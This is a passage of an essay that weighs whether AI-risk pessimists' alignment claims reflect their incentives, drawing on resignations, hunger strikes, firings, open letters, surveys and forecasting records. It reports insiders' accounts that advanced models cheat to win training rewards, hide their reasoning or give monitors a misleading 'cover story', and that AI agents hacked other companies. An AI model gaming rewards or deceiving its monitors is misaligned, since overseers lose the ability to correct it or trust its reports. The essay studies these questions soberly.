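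Still, his loss was limited, because he hadn't worked at Anthropic long enough to earn much equity and he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Nobody has published the value of what he gave up. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." That is a reply to people who think such warnings are marketing for AI companies, but not to people who think he wanted attention.

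Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited it while promising a bill to pause AI development, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public interest in AI risk that grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon couldn't have counted on all this, even with the organized help that Goertzel describes.

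Goertzel also says Coxon belonged to a network of people who feared AI before he worked at either company. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence about conditions inside the companies, since he might have reached the same conclusion without working there. But some of what he reports doesn't depend on his earlier views. He told Mills that models often recognize when someone is testing them, which other researchers can check. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared competition would force companies to cut corners. This is closer to a pessimistic claim about alignment than Kokotajlo's complaint is, but it is still mostly about the race.

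Other resignations have even less to do with alignment. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other that February. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI that month, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. People who compare AI to nuclear power usually want much stricter engineering, which suggests they think some engineering could work.

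The financial cost of a resignation is also easy to exaggerate in hindsight. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022, when it was a small startup, and its shares have since risen enormously. He couldn't have known how much more he might earn by staying, and he may have kept any shares that had already vested. The Inquirer notes that he has since appeared in a viral video with Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary, which had 5.8 million views. That attention was also hard to predict in 2022. His decision looks sincere, but we can't infer much about his motives at the time from the money he may have missed or the fame he later gained.

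### Who takes a pay cut to work on safety?

A less visible sacrifice is accepting a nonprofit salary when an AI company would pay more. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows the 2024 pay of six technical staff at METR. Including money from a related organization but not benefits, they earned between $144,693 and $268,462, with a median of about $227,000. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, earned $248,374.

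In the argument over MIRI's salaries, Thomas Kwa gave figures for OpenAI's Preparedness team that come to at least $810,000 a year, including shares. Compared with that, the METR researcher in the middle of the list gave up more than $580,000 a year. The comparison is rough because Kwa's figures are more recent and he guessed the value of the shares. Nonprofit pay has also risen, and the top METR salary Kwa mentioned would match many salaries at OpenAI. At that level, almost all of the difference is in shares, which could be worth a great deal or very little.

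Many METR researchers could probably get jobs at AI companies, since they test the models those companies build. At MIRI, Soares probably has a similar option, but Yudkowsky may not. Most campaigners, video makers and policy staff don't have the technical skills for a research job. The companies also hire people for policy and communications, but someone known for demanding that governments shut the industry down wouldn't be an obvious choice. For a creator who struggles to earn money from videos, a grant to talk about AI may be a raise.

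The argument from lower pay is strongest for technical researchers and weakest for the campaigners and commentators whom critics accuse most often. Accepting lower pay is also weak evidence of pessimism, because a researcher might choose METR for its independence, or because testing models seems worthwhile, without believing that alignment is failing.

### Retirement savings and hunger strikes

Nate Soares said in 2026 that he hadn't contributed to his 401(k), an American retirement account, for a decade. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026).

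Soares's decision not to save for retirement is good evidence of sincerity because he apparently made it long before he was famous, when few people would have noticed. The cost is smaller than it sounds, though. Someone who put $10,000 a year into an account earning 7% would have about $138,000 after ten years. Someone who didn't would have had $100,000 to spend or invest elsewhere, so they would have lost about $38,000, plus any tax advantages and employer contributions. Soares hasn't said how much he would have saved or what he did with the money.

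Not saving for retirement can also fit a very optimistic view. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that AI and robotics could make retirement savings irrelevant within 10 or 20 years by making everyone rich. So the fact that Soares isn't saving doesn't by itself show that he expects to be dead by then. We know he expects that only because he has said so.

Hunger strikes are harder to dismiss as small sacrifices. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its rivals did too.

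It is hard to believe the three men were pretending, because they knew they were risking their health and there are much safer ways to get on the news. They did also want publicity, and got some, and Trazzi already made videos about AI. Their beliefs about alignment research are less clear, because a hunger strike shows how strongly someone wants AI development to stop, not how they reached that view. In 2022 Reichstadter had also spent days on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the end of the national right to abortion, so his strike may reflect how he protests as much as how certain he is that AI is dangerous.

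### Subpoenas and firings

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner to deliver a subpoena demanding his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the dispute made it hard for his small organization to get insurance.

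Legal trouble can be a serious burden for a group with a handful of staff, even if it also brings sympathy and donations. But the groups didn't choose this burden, and there is little sign that they expected it, so the subpoenas aren't evidence of how much they were willing to sacrifice. Continuing to criticize OpenAI afterwards is better evidence. But their main complaints were about OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure and its lobbying against regulation, and a group could make both while believing that alignment was nearly solved.

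OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is more closely connected to alignment, but the two sides disagree about the reason. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but wouldn't give specifics, and did not link the firings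 to METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, though he considered that communication his job. Wang says the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says she had received that access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company, and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also deny leaking information to the press about a model that was harder to monitor.

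Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing which violations OpenAI has in mind. But the researchers' own account makes the firings weak evidence of sacrifice. If they thought they were following the normal rules, they didn't knowingly risk their jobs. Worry about AI also wasn't unusual at the company, where, by the researchers' count, 394 employees had signed the July petition for slower AI development.

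The letter makes one narrow pessimistic claim, that researchers are losing the ability to monitor advanced models by reading their reasoning. The three want companies to protect that ability and keep working with outside auditors, which suggests they think safety work can still succeed.

If the researchers are right that the firings have frightened their former colleagues, fewer warnings will come from inside OpenAI. The remaining ones will deserve more trust, because the people making them will know they could lose their jobs.

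### How the cases compare

| Who | Was the cost large? | Known in advance? | Offsetting rewards | Belief it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Yes, though he seems to have kept the equity | Yes | Fame, later a nonprofit | OpenAI won't act responsibly |
| Hinton | Probably not | Yes | A freer public voice | AI is dangerous in general |
| Coxon | Some pay and shares, value unknown | Yes | A huge audience | The AI race is dangerous |
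| Soares | Probably modest | Yes | Little until recently | AI will probably cause extinction |
| Hunger strikers | Yes, their health | Yes | Publicity | AI development should stop |
| Subpoenaed nonprofits | Yes, for small groups | Apparently not | Publicity and sympathy | OpenAI needs scrutiny |
| Fired researchers | Yes, their jobs | Disputed | Publicity | Models are getting harder to monitor |
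| METR researchers | Often, yes | Yes | Independence, standing | Testing AI is worthwhile |

Kokotajlo and the hunger strikers provide the best evidence of sincerity. Soares gave up less, but his choice is the most closely connected to a pessimistic claim about alignment, since he expects extinction largely because he thinks alignment will fail.

### Why do we mostly hear from people who left?

The news covers researchers who quit with a warning, but not those who stay because the work seems to be going well. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers, of whom 50 think alignment is failing, and a tenth of each group leaves in a year. The five pessimists who leave post warnings. The other fifteen leave for ordinary reasons, such as a better job, and hardly anyone notices. The public would hear the same five warnings if there were only 20 pessimists and a quarter of them left. The number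 of warnings is therefore weak evidence of what most of the staff think.

Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, according to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. Slightly more than half had therefore stayed, and we can't assume that those who left were all pessimists or that those who stayed were all optimists. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job.

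Disappointment can also make people more likely to speak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern in which a technology company supports a safety or ethics team for a while, then gradually defunds it, and some idealistic members go public. They know a lot about how the company treats safety, but they have often just lost an internal fight, which may make them gloomier about the whole field than colleagues whose projects kept their funding.

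Other pressures keep pessimists quiet. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have silenced anyone who signed it to protect their shares, and people who still work at an AI company may not want to damage its value or their careers. The unspoken opinions could be gloomier on average than the ones we hear.

### Have people made sacrifices for false beliefs?

People have made great sacrifices for false beliefs many times. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on May 21, 2011. The cost was enormous for him, he knew it in advance, and he had little to gain if he was wrong, so he would do better on these tests than nearly anyone in the table. In the 1850s, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophecy promised that the dead would rise and bring better herds, and tens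 of thousands of people starved.

People have also given up a great deal for beliefs that turned out to be true. Jeffrey Wigand lost a well-paid job at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and later publicly accused it of manipulating nicotine. His losses made him more believable, but he also knew how the company made cigarettes, and its internal documents supported much of what he said. Fitzpatrick had only his interpretation of the Bible. Former AI company staff fall in between. They may have seen models cheat or hide things from their testers, but they haven't seen whether alignment will work on superintelligence.

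A sacrifice can even make a belief harder to abandon. People who have sacrificed a lot for a conclusion have a reason to avoid finding out that they did it for nothing, which is the pressure toward consistency that Andrew Ng described. Kokotajlo and Coxon would now find it more embarrassing to say that alignment was going well than they would have before they quit. This needn't stop someone from changing their mind, and in late 2025 Kokotajlo publicly pushed his forecast for very powerful AI back to around 2030. But that change was about timing and didn't require him to say he had been wrong to leave OpenAI.

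## Do people without these incentives say the same things?

Another way to test whether incentives bias claims about alignment is to compare the views of people who don't have those incentives. If donations, attention or a mission produce pessimism, people who lack them, or who would gain from the opposite view, should be more hopeful. But they may also be more hopeful because they know less about the problem, so this test provides better evidence against bias than for it.

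The test also requires separating three claims: that alignment is off track, that AI may cause human extinction, and that AI development should slow down. People also want a slowdown for reasons other than alignment or extinction, and someone who thinks alignment is going badly might expect companies to notice in time to prevent extinction.

### What did AI company employees sign?

People who work at AI companies often receive shares as part of their pay, so bad news about alignment could lose them money. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies, more than 1,100 of these employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier." They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that advance.

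The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary." The signers also didn't mention extinction or say how alignment research was going. Soares accused them of "softpedaling." He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge wouldn't begin by praising the commutes it might allow. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the newsletter writer thezvi replied that the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people who disagreed about the risks could all sign.

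*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list of signers, includes 70 of their comments, and fewer than ten clearly say that methods for aligning or controlling AI are missing or behind schedule. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, wrote that technical controls and governance might keep humans in charge of superhuman AI but are "not on track to be ready." Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters."

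Others were more hopeful. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team studying how people can supervise more capable AI, called oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Many of the rest wrote about China, competition between companies or the need for regulation. The letter is therefore good evidence that worried and fairly hopeful insiders both want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that insiders think alignment is failing.

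We also can't tell how common these worries are. By the evening of July 28, the signers made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted by thezvi that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. A few days later the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Many who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, or may have disliked asking the government for help.

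Signing wasn't much of a sacrifice either. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, so some evidently thought signing could hurt them. A shared slowdown would also hurt a company less than stopping alone, because its rivals couldn't use the time to overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of faster progress, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development," which doesn't commit him to act first.

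The signers and the pessimists also overlap. Joe Carlsmith, who signed as an Anthropic employee, used to work at Open Philanthropy, and Coxon signed less than two months before he resigned. People who already feared AI may have joined these companies to make it safer. If so, their agreement with MIRI or Palisade is less independent than it appears from where they work, even though their financial interests differ.

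### What do insiders say about unreleased models?

The employees described in a November 2026 report were much gloomier. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult, "if not impossible," to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

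Mills's sources described two technical problems. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

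These people made pessimistic claims about alignment even though their shares would probably lose value if the public believed the claims. The sources were anonymous, so they gained no fame. But even if all two dozen worked at the two companies, they would be less than 1% of the staff, and when they described "many employees", they were partly reporting other people's opinions. Some also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, so they may have been trying to win an internal argument through the press.

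Critics reply that company staff can gain from frightening statements too. "Too powerful to release" makes a product sound impressive, and Anthropic had gone public five days before the article appeared. Andrew Ng's list of incentives includes impressing investors and winning rules that burden competitors. These incentives are a good reason to be skeptical when insiders say how powerful their models are, but they explain less well why insiders say they can't control them. A business that is about to give an AI agent access to its files doesn't want to hear that the agent may deceive its own developers, and an AI company earns nothing from customers on a model it doesn't release.

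The companies' official replies were milder. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that "the hardest safety work is still ahead." In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that the models were hard to control.

### What have safety researchers at the companies published?

Published research is easier to check than anonymous interviews. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help within 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into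 readable text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

Lindsey also confirmed part of what Mills's sources had said. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team has an incentive to emphasize this, because its tools become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less informative. But the measurements come from two rival companies, and neither benefits from telling customers that its new model is harder to supervise.

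Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes their turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" toward problems whose solutions they can test. The two teams follow each other's work, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. According to *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Neel Nanda has also written that no current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. His view is close to MIRI's, even though his employer is trying to build advanced AI. Nanda concludes that researchers should keep improving imperfect tools, because protecting people from the systems that come before superintelligence would be worthwhile by itself.

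In an investigation of Claude's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." This admission is against the company's interest, since customers depend on those tests. But Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its released models over time, and it gave some evidence that better training was the cause. The second finding benefits Anthropic, so it deserves more checking, but a pessimist who cites the first should also cite the second.

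People who benefit from optimism about alignment make many of the same complaints about it, which is hard to explain if donors and YouTube audiences are the main source of pessimism. They mostly don't go as far as Yudkowsky and Soares. Their own incentives may make them too cautious in what they say, or Yudkowsky and Soares may be claiming more than the evidence supports.

### What do people with less at stake think?

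Most surveys are about extinction rather than alignment. The best-known ones are from before 2025, so they show what people thought before AI agents began hacking companies and aren't a guide to current opinion.

| Group | Year | Median chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (not all saw every question) | 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording, for extinction or something similarly bad |
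| AI experts in a tournament with 80 specialists | 2022 | 3% for extinction by 2100 |
| 89 superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | 0.38% for extinction by 2100 |
| 11 people chosen because AI risk worried them | 2023 | 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| 11 people chosen because they were skeptical | 2023 | 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 |

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in the first row. Henry reports that between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, though critics thought the questions were biased toward alarming answers. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Most of the researchers earn their living from AI, which gives them an interest in the technology having a good reputation.

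AI Impacts also briefly explained the alignment problem and asked researchers about it. Just over half called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on those other problems. About 35% thought slower AI progress would be better for humanity, while about 38% preferred faster progress. So in 2023 many ordinary researchers considered alignment hard and took extinction seriously without wanting to slow down.

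The lower rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting world events. In the 2022 tournament, they spent months exchanging arguments with experts but still thought at the end that extinction from AI was about eight times less likely than the AI experts did. We would expect this result if incentives or selection had made AI experts too gloomy, but also if the superforecasters understood AI less well.

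To find out why people disagreed, the institute brought together 11 concerned and 11 skeptical participants for eight weeks in 2023. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast the world would change over the following decades, and about how much evidence someone needs before believing in anything as unusual as human extinction. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or that they expected very different things in the next few years.

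The two groups' forecasts were much closer on longer timescales. The skeptics' median probability of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. The skeptics took the danger seriously but expected people to have much more time, which makes alignment research more likely to succeed.

In 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the tournament's shorter-term forecasts that could be checked by then. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. That makes the superforecasters' 0.38% less reassuring, because people who expect slow progress will expect little danger from AI this century, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% was right. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of the institute, which still published estimates that make the funder's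 worries look exaggerated.

Some independent academics still reject the pessimists' view after the events of 2026. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI," published that November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They think AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change, and they want governments to strengthen society's defenses.

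Kapoor and his co-authors disagree with pessimists mainly about how much depends on alignment, and their argument doesn't require alignment research to be going well. Kapoor and Narayanan became well known through their book *AI Snake Oil*, so they too have reputations to protect. But neither MIRI's donors nor a mission to halt AI can explain why they want institutions to prepare for serious harm.

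Well-known figures don't always get gloomier as their audiences grow, either. Geoffrey Hinton introduced a lecture by Christiano in Toronto in November 2026 and said that "we still have a good chance of managing the risks." Christiano refused to state a probability. He said that whether the chance was 5%, 50% or 90%, it was plausible enough that people needed to prepare.

### Have the pessimists forecast well?

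If pessimists are exaggerating for some reward, their predictions should be wrong more often than other people's, usually because they are too gloomy. Yudkowsky has the longest record, with public predictions going back to the 1990s.

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, collected several of Yudkowsky's early mistakes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

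Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he later disowned much of what he wrote at that age. Garfinkel also set out to list mistakes, so his examples can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. But in both that forecast and his present view, Yudkowsky reasoned from theory to a technological catastrophe that had no precedent, which is a fair reason to have less confidence in his present view. The second forecast is harder to attribute to pessimism, because it was wildly optimistic about what his team could do.

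Yudkowsky did better in a disagreement with Christiano about whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In early 2022, Christiano recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). No money was at stake. Christiano proposed giving Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if it happened, because Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely. If it didn't happen, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is not much higher than 84%.

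In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The prediction market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano confirmed the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck played a large part, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which neither system did.

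We can compare these forecasts by how many bits of surprise the result should have caused each person. A result given a 50% probability counts as one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Yudkowsky gave 16%, or 2.6 bits, and Christiano gave 8%, or 3.6 bits. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a similar outcome 8.6%, or 3.5 bits, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, or 5.4 bits. Yudkowsky did best of the four, though he also thought AI would probably fail. A commenter on Christiano's post who guessed 30% did better than any of them.

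We can't learn much from one result about who understands AI. Christiano at first suggested that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano accepted that such a small change could be right.

The result also concerned what AI can do, so it bears on alignment only indirectly. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. In a hard takeoff, AI would improve very suddenly, leaving less time for alignment research.

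Pessimists have made very few checkable predictions about alignment itself. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they couldn't find a clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days." They discussed a bet on rapid economic growth before 2045. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was about to end, so he would have little use for the money.

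Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't wiped out humanity by 2030. Ignoring interest, someone who accepted those terms only for profit would have to think extinction was at least 50% likely. But Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets, so the terms aren't a reliable guide to what he believed.

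Pessimists sometimes publish estimates that are more hopeful than their earlier ones. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for several possible futures after the July letter and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose a careful path. However, he changed his mind about politics, and the evidence that prompted the change was agreement with his own side.

### What would be a fair score?

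A fair score would include every dated forecast a person had made, so that neither critics nor admirers could choose the examples. It would give recent forecasts more weight than those the person made at age 20, and compare each one with what others predicted at the time. It would separate forecasts about capabilities from forecasts about alignment, since someone can be good at predicting what AI will do and bad at predicting whether researchers can control it. It would also cover many pessimists, because we can learn little about Kokotajlo or Palisade from Yudkowsky's mistakes.

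For alignment, the forecasts would have to be about results that researchers can measure within a year or two. A pessimist could have correctly predicted that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning would be harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but would have been wrong to predict that biased reasoning would get worse in each new Claude model. Twenty or thirty forecasts like these, with probabilities attached, would be much better evidence than one mathematics contest.

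Even a good score on near-term forecasts would leave open how likely extinction is. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear connection between how accurate people had been about the near future and how likely they thought extinction was.
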